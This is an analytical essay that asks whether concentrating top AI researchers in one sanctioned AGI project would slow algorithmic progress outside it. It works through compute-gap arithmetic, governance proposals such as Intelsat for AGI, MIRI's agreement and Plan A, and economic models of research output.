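# Would employing most top AI researchers in one sanctioned project slow algorithmic progress elsewhere?

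## The claim and the steps it depends on

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that lets a developer reach a given AI capability with less computing power. Better network designs, training recipes and choices of training data eventually let a modest data centre produce a system that once needed an enormous one. This complicates proposals to confine the most advanced ("frontier") AI development to a sanctioned project, the one organisation that governments allow to do it. The project would start with far more computing power than anybody else, but its advantage would shrink as outsiders learned to do the same with less. Outsiders here are all the researchers and organisations that the project does not employ, whether or not they obey its rules.

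If a small group of elite researchers produces a disproportionate share of advances, a sanctioned project that employed most of them might slow algorithmic progress everywhere else, an effect called the talent brake here. The strength of this effect is a separate question from whether a sanctioned project is a good idea.

### How a lead in computing power wears away

Developers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Suppose the project's best system took $10^{27}$ FLOP to train, and the largest run outsiders can manage is $10^{25}$, a hundredth as much. Suppose also that the compute needed to train that system falls threefold each year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this rate from earlier measurements. Training the system would then take about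 $3.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP after one year and $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ after two. A little after the fourth year it would take $10^{25}$, and outsiders could train it without buying more chips.

In general, if the gap is a factor $G$ and the compute needed falls by a factor $r$ each year, outsiders need

$$T = \frac{\ln G}{\ln r}$$

years to close it. For $G = 100$ and $r = 3$ that is 4.2 years. A talent brake that halved the pace, so that each threefold fall took two years, would stretch this to 8.4 years. The estimates behind $r$ are uncertain, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts the rate higher than earlier work did, though broadly in line with it. A higher rate means less time.

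The example concerns catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone else has already reached. Catching up may well be easier than reaching the capability first, since outsiders at least know it is possible. After four years, they have matched only what the project had at the start, while the project may have advanced further.

### The kind of project at issue

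The philosopher William MacAskill gives a concrete design for such a project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He presents the paper as work in progress from a line of research he does not plan to continue. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the people who now do them. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental body that ran communications satellites.

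The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely. China, other economies and very large companies could join later. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone, but major decisions, such as releasing a model's trained parameters (its "weights"), would need the support of two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. The project would contract the work to one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

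In MacAskill's summary, members agree to ban all frontier training outside the project. His draft treaty is less strict and lets a member train a model above $10^{27}$ FLOP if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the model is not meaningfully gaining the ability to automate AI research. Countries that stay out but refrain from such training receive a share of the equity and access to some models, while those that do not refrain lose all AI-related trade. These terms restrict large training runs but leave a university group or a small company free to look for better methods at small scale, so the draft lets the project revise the threshold as algorithmic efficiency improves.

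In return, the members would get at least a short monopoly, which would give them time to pause. MacAskill highly values even pauses of a few months each during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. He would accept earlier AGI in return for a developer far enough ahead to pause and resume development.

Some of the reasons for the United States to join an international project concern talent. The project would gain access to researchers from other countries, who might hesitate to help build AGI for a wholly dominant America. It would also help to recruit the best American researchers, who might not want to work for a government, and make them more willing to accept "arduous" security measures. Other governments could threaten to forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects. These reasons all concern how good researchers benefit a project, but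 the argument that employing them would slow algorithmic progress elsewhere also depends on everyone else being worse off without them.

### Five steps

That further claim breaks down as follows.

1. A few people produce much of the progress. What counts is research input, the number of researchers weighted by how much each contributes, and the weights would have to be very unequal. One reason they might be is research taste, skill at choosing which ideas and experiments are worth trying. If progress comes mainly from bigger computers or from thousands of small contributions, hiring the elite takes little away from outsiders. Formal models of research output test this, together with studies that trace past efficiency gains to particular inventions.

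2. The project can hire these people and keep them. They would have to be identifiable, willing, and resident in countries that let them go. Counts of researchers give the size of the task and the share of it that lies in China. Historical cases of scientists whom governments paid to stay put, and recent bidding among AI companies, give some idea of the price.

3. Their findings stay inside. Spillover is knowledge that reaches outsiders through papers, staff moves, released models or theft. One channel is the open-weight model, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The history of scientists in seclusion is relevant evidence, and so is the record of newer laboratories that started from other people's published work.

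4. The people left outside cannot replace them. Talented researchers who were second in line may do nearly as well once they get the money and the jobs. They also need experiment compute, computing power for testing ideas as distinct from training the final model or serving users, and a shortage of it could hold them back with or without a talent brake. Episodes in which a field suddenly lost its leading scientists come closest to a direct test. New laboratories that did well without famous staff are weaker evidence, because nobody knows how they would have done with such staff.

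5. AI systems cannot replace them either. MacAskill considers a future in which American leaders take seriously a gain in algorithmic efficiency of five orders of magnitude within a year. Outsiders who moved at that speed would close the hundredfold gap in about five months, whoever employed the humans. Measurements of AI-assisted research show how close such systems are to doing this work.

Most of these steps are matters of degree. If the project hires only half of the elite researchers, or if their replacements are two thirds as good, it still slows progress elsewhere, but by less. But either spillover or automation could remove almost all of the slowdown, however well the recruiting had gone. The steps also conflict with each other. Keeping findings inside requires restrictions on travel, publication and conversation that make a job unattractive, so a project that secures its ideas thoroughly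 may attract fewer of the people it wants.

### Slower outside, slower inside, and a wider gap

Discussions of centralisation often run together three effects that can occur separately. Write $C$ for the compute that each side has and $A$ for how efficiently its methods use that compute. The project's advantage is then

$$\frac{C_{\text{project}} \times A_{\text{project}}}{C_{\text{outside}} \times A_{\text{outside}}}.$$

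The talent brake's only effect is to slow the growth of $A_{\text{outside}}$. Centralisation may also slow the growth of $A_{\text{project}}$, for reasons largely unrelated to outsiders. The size of the gap depends on all four terms.

Suppose that both sides start with equally good methods and that, once the project exists, progress inside and outside it drops from threefold to twofold a year. Outsiders now need 6.6 years instead of 4.2 to reach the capability in the earlier example, so the project has slowed them, but its advantage is still a hundredfold. Now suppose instead that the project hires nobody and governments give it ten times more chips. Its advantage rises to a thousandfold, but outsiders still reach that capability in 4.2 years.

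Which of these matters depends on the purpose. If the aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability from outsiders for as long as possible, only the outsiders' own pace and chips matter. To be able to pause, the project needs to know how long outsiders would take to reach the point where it stopped. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats a lead in this second way, as time the leader can use to go slowly. Pooling compute would lengthen the lead. More bureaucracy and less innovation would shorten it, and so might China centralising in response or acting against Taiwan to slow the Americans down. The note leaves the net effect open.

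The Chinese response is a particular problem for the talent brake, because a visible effort to gather the world's best researchers in one place could persuade a rival government to train and fund more of its own. $A_{\text{outside}}$ might then grow faster than it would have without the project's hiring.

### Other ways to slow the same thing

Several proposals are meant to control algorithmic progress without hiring anyone. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a likely cause of human extinction. They propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would forbid training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16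 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer.

Scher and colleagues dislike that ban but give three reasons for thinking it unavoidable. First, if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch falls to a third each year. (At that rate, the 16-chip allowance would have to fall below one chip in about two and a half years.) Second, progress also comes in jumps, which may arrive with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or roughly two years' worth of ordinary progress. Third, a quite different approach to AI might need far less compute from the beginning, so limits on chips would miss it.

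They would enforce the ban through whistleblowers, intelligence work and interviews with researchers, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training uses approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Unlike a talent brake, the ban applies to everyone with the skills, whoever employs them. It does not matter which researchers are best, and there is no stock of new findings to keep secret. The drawback is that the ban restricts scientific work, a step they call controversial and normally a bad idea.

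Plan A takes nearly the opposite position on secrecy. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its AI 2027 scenario, released the plan in July 2026, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that its central aim is to delay superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of AI chips and put nearly all existing ones into data centres that both sides can audit. Existing companies would keep training models there, under a ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise together, so Plan A has no single project.

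Total research transparency, as the plan calls it, would make almost all algorithms, code and experiments public immediately, while model weights and some of the data would stay secret. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, contrasts this openness with competing projects' current practice of hoarding their secrets. The supplement *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that better algorithms are now a company's main protection against competitors, so a company that must share each discovery immediately has less reason to race for the next. It counts this as a second safeguard, after direct limits on the rate of algorithmic progress.

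Plan A also steers growth towards compute, so that most improvement comes from larger training runs in places that inspectors can see. Regulators would favour new methods that don't spread easily, such as huge libraries of training tasks or scale-dependent innovations. The efficiency gain from a scale-dependent innovation grows with the amount of training compute, so a hidden project with few chips would get little from it.

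The pace of research still matters under this plan because a government could run a hidden project. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the planners expect a cheating government could conceal about 1.5% of its chips, and estimate it would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. Improvements in chips and algorithms also limit any such deal, because once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, nobody can verify who is training one.

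Some critics in the online discussion of Plan A think its approach is backwards. They argue that researchers who can talk freely will eventually find and publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman system on modest hardware, and that inspecting data centres won't help after that. They would make it a crime to share advanced methods with people who lack a security clearance, as American law already does for parts of nuclear and radar research. They point out that most advances in AI so far, including the transformer, spread because someone shared them freely.

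Plan A's defenders reply that secrecy would leave a few officials, and company employees with a conflict of interest, to judge the risk. They also ask what would keep the United States and China honest if both governments had an extremely efficient method that nobody else knew about. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, argues for openness, drawing on experience of having to guess in advance which questions to ask companies. The researcher concedes that full transparency would wipe out very valuable company secrets and give up much of the American lead over China, and expects the world to settle for something weaker.

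The critics are right that publication speeds up outsiders, and Plan A largely agrees. They disagree about whether covert projects or bad regulation is the greater danger, and evidence about researchers cannot settle that question.

### Why a project that publishes gains little from its staff

Employing most top AI researchers in one project is meant to slow algorithmic progress elsewhere by keeping their discoveries from outsiders. If the project publishes those discoveries, outsiders lose only the chance to work with the researchers.

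The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives what it calls very rough estimates of the share of algorithmic progress that would leak under different rules. Under total transparency, 67% would leak, and the remainder would be mostly large datasets. If researchers worked inside a security boundary but could go home, about 47% would leak, mainly in their heads, because an algorithmic idea is often short enough to memorise. If they could neither leave nor communicate with anyone outside, 14% would leak.

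Suppose that elite researchers account for 60% of progress, that the project hires all of them and nobody replaces them, and that outsiders previously benefited from all progress. The outsiders' new pace, as a fraction of their old one, is then 0.4 plus 0.6 times the share of the project's progress that leaks. The last column applies this to the 4.2 years in the first example.

| Rule for the project's research | Share that leaks | Outsiders' pace | Years to close a hundredfold gap |
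|---|---|---|---|
| Everything reaches outsiders | 100% | 1.00 | 4.2 |
| Total research transparency | 67% | 0.80 | 5.2 |
| Researchers come and go, reports redacted | 47% | 0.68 | 6.1 |
| Researchers sealed in | 14% | 0.48 | 8.7 |

The 60% figure and the absence of replacements are both assumptions that favor a larger slowdown. Even with them, the slowdown is only about one year if the project is fully transparent, compared with more than four if the researchers are sealed off. Most of the effect therefore comes from sealing them off, which would also make recruiting hardest.

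The assumption that outsiders used to benefit from every discovery is also generous, because leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. If less than 67% of their discoveries reach outsiders today, a project that hired their staff and published to Plan A's standard would speed up outsiders' progress.

A project that publishes its research could still slow outsiders by leaving its own researchers less time to develop new methods. People who spend their days on safety testing, or waiting for permission to run the next experiment, produce fewer methods for anyone to copy. Outsiders would then slow down because the project itself had, so its lead would not necessarily grow.

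## Models of how research output depends on who does it

A simple formula shows how much outsiders lose when the project hires elite researchers. Suppose that the people it hires used to supply a share $s$ of all research input, so outsiders keep $1-s$. If every researcher's work were separate, outsiders' pace would fall in proportion. In practice, people working at the same time partly duplicate one another, so losing some of them costs less than their share. Economists allow for this with an exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

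$$\text{new pace} = (1-s)^{\lambda} \times \text{old pace}$$

Pace here means the logarithm of the yearly gain in efficiency, so halving it turns a ninefold gain into a threefold one.

If $s = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, outsiders' pace drops to $0.2^{0.5}$, or about 45% of what it was. A threefold yearly gain becomes about 1.6-fold, and closing a hundredfold gap takes 9.4 years instead of 4.2. The values of $s$ and $\lambda$ are assumptions. The formula also leaves out spillover and replacements, either of which would shorten the delay.

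### Duplicated work and harder ideas

This duplication is usually called the "stepping on toes" effect, including in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Its size in AI research is uncertain. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses an exponent of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 staff, and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. With $s = 0.8$, outsiders take 6.8 years to close the gap if the exponent is 0.3, and 12.9 years if it is 0.7.

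If duplication gets worse as the number of researchers rises, the first departures from a crowded field reduce its output only slightly, and later ones reduce it more. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* contains a stricter version of this idea, in which effective research input is the smaller of two things: the labour and equipment available, and the capacity to divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. If outsiders had more people than they could coordinate, their effective input would not fall until the project had hired away the excess.

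The formula also ignores the fact that easy ideas run out. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses an equation from growth economics that includes this:

$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

$A$ is the level of the technology, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it improves, $R$ is research output, $\delta$ is a constant, and $\beta$ measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If $\beta$ is above zero, constant research effort yields smaller percentage gains over time, so sustaining a threefold gain each year requires research effort that keeps growing.

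Suppose that outsiders' research input doubles every year and that this growth sustains the threefold gains. The project then hires away the researchers who supply 80% of that input, and afterwards takes the same share of each year's newcomers. The remaining input still doubles every year, and outsiders use up the easy ideas more slowly. They close the hundredfold gap in 6.1 years instead of 9.4. However long the contest lasts, the hiring never delays them by more than about 2.3 years, the time a group that doubles yearly takes to grow fivefold.

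| | Nobody hired | 80% of input hired |
|---|---|---|
| Outside input doubles every year | 4.2 years | 6.1 years |
| Outside input stops growing | 9.5 years | 21 years |

In the bottom row, the project hires no established researchers, but newcomers stop joining the outsiders. This delays outsiders more than if the project took 80% of the input and the rest kept doubling. Where new researchers go each year would therefore matter more than a single round of hiring famous researchers. Tadepalli cites figures showing that OpenAI's staff has recently grown about 2.3-fold a year.

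### How unequal researchers are

The share $s$ depends on how many people the project hires and on how much the best of them exceed the rest. A common way to describe very unequal quantities, such as wealth, is the Pareto distribution. In it, the proportion of people who contribute more than some amount $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$, and a smaller $\alpha$ (alpha) means more inequality. If the least productive person contributes $x_0$, the top fraction $p$ of researchers are those above the threshold $x_0\,p^{-1/\alpha}$. The average contribution above any threshold is a fixed multiple of that threshold, so the top group's share of the total is

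$$s = p \times p^{-1/\alpha} = p^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 1.5$, the top 1% of researchers supply about 22% of research input. At $\alpha = 1.16$, where input is more unequal and the top fifth supply four fifths of the total, the top 1% supply about 53%. A small elite would therefore not be enough to reach the 80% share in the opening example. The project would have to hire the top fifth of all researchers at $\alpha = 1.16$, and slightly more than half of them at $\alpha = 1.5$.

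Neither value of $\alpha$ was estimated from data on AI researchers. It is hard to estimate $\alpha$ from papers and citations, even though they are easy to count. If a paper has forty authors, its author list doesn't show who had the ideas. Fame itself attracts collaborators, chips and citations, so whoever took over a famous researcher's position might inherit part of that researcher's output. Some widely cited work, such as a survey article, saves no computing power, while companies keep valuable methods unpublished. Estimates of $\alpha$ also depend heavily on a few extreme cases, so one very successful paper can move them.

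*TastyBench* tests whether language models can predict which research approaches will work. It ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations, as a stand-in for research taste. But $\alpha$ depends on how much better one paper did than another, which a ranking doesn't show. Bibliometric work can establish that recognition is very uneven, but not how much progress would be lost if particular people left.

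*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, represents inequality between researchers through judgements about their research taste. It calculates research effort as average taste multiplied by the rate at which a company completes experiments. The model assigns a taste of 1 to the median researcher and 3.7 to one at the 99.9th percentile. It fits a lognormal curve through these two points, so each additional standard deviation in rank multiplies taste by the same factor. The developers checked the curve's shape against a survey with twelve respondents, but they advise readers to treat the survey with great caution. They also say that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

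These assumptions imply far less inequality than either Pareto curve does. The table gives each top group's share of total input, and then the years outsiders would need to close the hundredfold gap under the simple formula with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Researchers hired | Pareto, α = 1.16 | Pareto, α = 1.5 | AI Futures' spread of taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 53%; 6.1 years | 22%; 4.7 years | 3%; 4.3 years |
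| Top 10% | 73%; 8.0 years | 46%; 5.7 years | 20%; 4.7 years |
| Top 50% | 91%; 13.9 years | 79%; 9.2 years | 66%; 7.2 years |

If the last column is right, hiring a small elite hardly slows anyone else. One critic of the model doubts the column because top researchers also choose directions for everybody else, which a plain average of individual taste doesn't capture. The developers had meant to replace the average with something better but ran out of time. They say a faithful version would need to track how much experiment compute each person controls.

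The last column may also be too low because of how the simple formula handles duplicated work. It counts losing a researcher worth ten ordinary ones as losing ten people, then discounts the loss because those ten would have duplicated some of each other's work, which a single researcher doesn't do. In the AI Futures model, the discount for duplication applies to coding labour, while a loss of taste reduces progress in full. Without any discount, the figure for outsiders after the project hires the top 1% at $\alpha = 1.16$ would be 8.9 years instead of 6.1.

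### When computing power is scarce

Researchers who spend their time waiting for chips are less of a loss. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats labour and experiment compute as separate possible bottlenecks, because more of one may do little without more of the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute $K$ and labour $L$ into a single quantity, research effort:

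$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on compute, and the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ (sigma), describes how easily a company can use one input in place of the other. When $\sigma$ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and careful thought can replace experiments. They are complements when $\sigma$ is below 1, which means each is of limited use without the other. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula reduces to $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, the Cobb-Douglas function. When $\sigma$ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

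A laboratory might have enough staff to design forty experiments a week but only enough chips to run ten. If $\sigma$ is zero, half the staff could leave without reducing the number of useful experiments. If the laboratory had enough chips to run all forty, losing half the staff would halve its output.

The next table applies this to outsiders who lose 80% of their research labour. It starts from equal weights on two balanced inputs and keeps $\lambda = 0.5$. Each figure is their remaining pace relative to outsiders with the same chips and all their staff.

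| Elasticity σ | Outsiders keep all their compute | Outsiders have a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Since a sanctioned project would probably hold most of the chips, the right-hand column is closer to the proposal. If compute and researchers are complements, hiring researchers away from outsiders who already lack chips slows them little further. If they are substitutes, outsiders short of chips rely on talented researchers to compensate, so losing them slows outsiders more. The case for hiring elite researchers on top of restricting chips therefore depends a good deal on $\sigma$.

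Whitfill and Wu estimate $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, compute and labor are probably substitutes. Using raw computing power, they estimate an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. The estimate falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, when they replace raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, measured as its research compute divided by the compute in a frontier training run. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

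The two results conflict because they apply different prices to much the same behaviour. Companies have spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. A unit of raw compute has become much cheaper relative to wages, so if that is the price used, the growing share suggests that they are substituting compute for labour. But frontier models have grown so quickly that an experiment near their size has become more expensive relative to wages. If that price is used instead, the growing share suggests that companies can't do without compute.

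Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this could badly distort the second estimate, because it amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The first estimate is also fragile, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards and to 0.89, on the complements side of 1, with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu also treat all staff as equally good, so their data can help show how having fewer staff affects a company, but not how losing its best staff does.

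Forecasters mostly choose values near the middle of the range for the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute. The AI Futures Project uses about 0.87, which makes the two slight complements. Drawing on interviews and surveys, its modellers estimate that ten times more experiment compute would raise research effort about 2.5-fold, while a hundred times more coders would only double it. If those rates also hold for losses, outsiders would slow by about a fifth if they lost 80% of their coders, and by nearly half if they lost 80% of their experiment compute. These figures don't include the effect of research taste, so losing coders could slow outsiders further if those who leave take good judgement with them.

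*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published the day after its plan, gives a larger figure. It estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. That estimate applies to a period when AI systems do much of the research. The post lists as an open problem how much software progress would slow if regulators limited only large experiments.

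METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a Cobb-Douglas form. It puts labour's share of the combined returns to labour and compute between 0.12 and 0.35, values it calls basically educated guesses. With the model's other settings, this gives an exponent on labour of roughly 0.1 to 0.35, rather than the 0.5 used above. If outsiders lost 80% of their research input, they would then keep 57% to 86% of their pace and close the hundredfold gap in 4.9 to 7.4 years.

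Cobb-Douglas implies that infinite compute would produce infinitely fast progress even with a fixed staff, which is a common objection to using it. METR's note argues that this has little effect on its forecast, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period that matters. If the project hired 80% of the labour input, the change elsewhere would be smaller still, a factor of five. A larger weakness for this question is that the note deliberately leaves out research taste as a separate skill.

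### Work that only a few people can do

All the formulas so far add researchers up, so enough mediocre people can always replace one excellent person. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible for AI research, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's alternative divides research into tasks that complement one another. He uses it to study humans working with AI systems that can do only some of the tasks, but it also works for elite and ordinary researchers. Suppose that a tenth of research tasks require elite skill, that elite researchers make up a tenth of the workforce, that everyone is equally productive at the tasks they can do, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, the baseline Tadepalli borrows from an Epoch AI model.

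If the project hires 80% of elite researchers, or 8% of the workforce, total research output outside the project falls to 77% of its old level, even before allowing for duplication. That loss is large for the number of people hired, but bearable, because the remaining elite researchers can drop everything else and do the tasks nobody else can. Output falls to 20% if the project hires 99% of the elite, and research stops if it hires them all and nobody else learns the skill.

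In this model, a project that hired most of the elite, even four fifths of them, would slow progress elsewhere only modestly. The slowdown would become severe only when the project hired the last few, who are probably the hardest to recruit. Training is also crucial, because a handful of outsiders who learned the scarce skill would relieve the bottleneck, even if they were far less impressive than the people who had left.

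It is hard to say how much work is of this kind. One participant in the online debate about these models thinks that much of what talented researchers contribute is fairly banal, such as running many experiments efficiently and building on existing ideas in straightforward ways. Ordinary researchers could presumably do much of that work.

### SlowCorp and the company of slow thinkers

Greenblatt and Lifland try to work around the shortage of data by comparing two imaginary companies. NormalCorp is a future leading AI company with 4,000 researchers and engineers, 10 million H100 chips and a year to work. It employs perhaps a fifth of the thousand best people in the world, but most of its staff are more ordinary. SlowCorp has 800 people, none better than the median at a leading company today, and only a week to work. It has 500 million chips, so that both companies use the same total amount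 of computing power.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's entire output. He and Lifland use the comparison to argue that fast automated researchers would speed up progress by a similar factor or more. The drop from NormalCorp to SlowCorp also bears on the talent brake, because the two companies would make equal progress if only compute mattered.

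The comparison has a serious drawback here because SlowCorp has a fiftieth of the time as well as fewer and weaker staff, while outsiders who lost their elite colleagues would have as much time as before. With Greenblatt and Lifland's exponent of 0.7, the smaller staff counts as roughly a threefold cut in labour. They give no separate figure for the loss of everyone above the median, though they think the quality of the best researchers matters more than that of the median researcher.

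In the online debate, Greenblatt gave a second example that isolates ability somewhat better. He imagined a company with all of OpenAI's resources, but whose employees think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He thinks this company would be perhaps ten times slower than OpenAI. Slow thinking and lower ability both contribute to that slowdown, so his guess implies that losing everyone above the median would slow OpenAI by less than a factor of ten.

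Greenblatt aimed this example at models in which compute and labour are such strong complements that improving the researchers soon stops helping, because compute runs short. He finds it suspicious that this limit should fall exactly at the ability level of the people OpenAI happens to employ. He also points out that compute for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude in thirteen years, while the number of researchers has grown by three or four. If the two were strong complements, adding more of one of them should by now be almost worthless.

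The main reply is that the relevant input is near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed far less than raw compute. On this view, the slow company would have more chips than its staff could use, so its researchers would never ask for more. Real researchers constantly ask for more, so they are not in that position. The defender of this view still called the example the strongest argument against it, because the slow company could surely find some use for spare chips, such as automated searches through network designs.

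Another reply is that SlowCorp's employees, who have 625,000 chips each, would not know what to do with them under current working habits. If AI research had always had few people and abundant chips, it would rely much more on automated searches and on training runs that finish within a day. By the same reasoning, outsiders who suddenly lost their best people would do worst in the first months, then recover some ground as they reorganised.

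A third objection assumes that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this with growing wheat, where a farm would fail with a hundredth of its usual water but grow little extra with a hundred times more. They doubt that this effect makes a big difference in AI. If it does, losing researchers would slow progress more than an equal gain would speed it up, which weakens their argument about automation but strengthens the case that removing top researchers slows progress.

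### Researchers' own estimates

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine thirty AI copies of every employee, each thinking thirty times faster, for 900 times as much thinking in total, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate.

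Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. Their estimates of the speedup in AI progress ranged from about 2 to 20 times. The most cautious expected three years of progress to take two years, and thirty years of progress to take ten. Another expected sixty years of progress in three years.

If 900 times more labour yields 2 to 20 times more progress, the implied exponent on labour is between about 0.10 and 0.44, which overlaps with the range from METR's note. With these exponents, losing 80% of their labour would leave outsiders with 49% to 85% of their pace, and closing a hundredfold gap would take 4.9 to 8.5 years. This is a bold extrapolation from an enormous increase in labour to a moderate loss. If labour and compute are complements, a loss has a larger effect than these exponents suggest. The sample was also small and came from the interviewers'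 own professional networks.

The interviewees disagreed about research taste, which matters most for a project that hires the elite. Two thought better-designed experiments would speed up experimental work by only 10% to 15%, while two others estimated a two- to fivefold gain. One argued that many people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another thought the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest, so people who reliably picked those few would be extremely valuable.

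They also said that coding time limits small experiments more than chips do, and one researcher said that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is limited more by talent than by compute. Other methods work only at large scale. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may not have improved the earliest GPT models. Losing good researchers would therefore slow outsiders most in small-scale work that needs little compute, which they could still do under restrictions on chips.

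## Studies that trace past efficiency gains to their sources

The effect on outsiders of losing their best researchers depends on what those researchers have been contributing. Several groups have tried to trace the sources of past efficiency gains by retraining old designs, comparing hundreds of released models, or checking who wrote the papers. They disagree even on how large the gains were.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

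Anson Ho collects the published estimates in a newsletter essay for Epoch AI. His own 2024 paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that algorithmic progress was about threefold a year for pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker reached the same figure in 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho also worked on, gives sixfold. Aaron Scher of MIRI measured how quickly the compute needed to reach given levels of capability fell. His median was 16-fold a year, and his overall estimate was 20-fold. Ho's current best guess is tenfold, including the later stages of training.

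| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Years to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 4.2 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2× to 40× | 4.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× | 2.6 |
| Ho's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 2.0 |
| Scher's overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× | 1.5 |

The first three ranges are 95% intervals and the last two are 80% intervals. Outsiders would wait between six and eleven years at the low ends of the ranges and about one year at the high ends. If hiring most top researchers into the project halved the pace of progress elsewhere, it would add four years to the wait at a threefold rate but only a year and a half at a twentyfold rate.

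The ranges are wide because both kinds of study have weaknesses. Studies that draw a line through the models that used the least compute at each level of capability often have only a handful of data points. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a gain of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million. Studies that fit a statistical model to more data have to make assumptions about the laboratories. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have biased the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as low as a ninth of the estimate.

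Scher's method measures catch-up progress, which is what matters to outsiders chasing a capability that the project already has. But his estimate probably overstates how fast they would progress if the project were closed. A model that reaches an old capability with little compute has often learned from a larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the compute, and the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. A project that kept its models to itself would deny outsiders this shortcut for any capability that only the project had. Distillation can't be the whole explanation for the measured gains, because some studies tried to exclude it and, as Ho notes, still found very fast progress.

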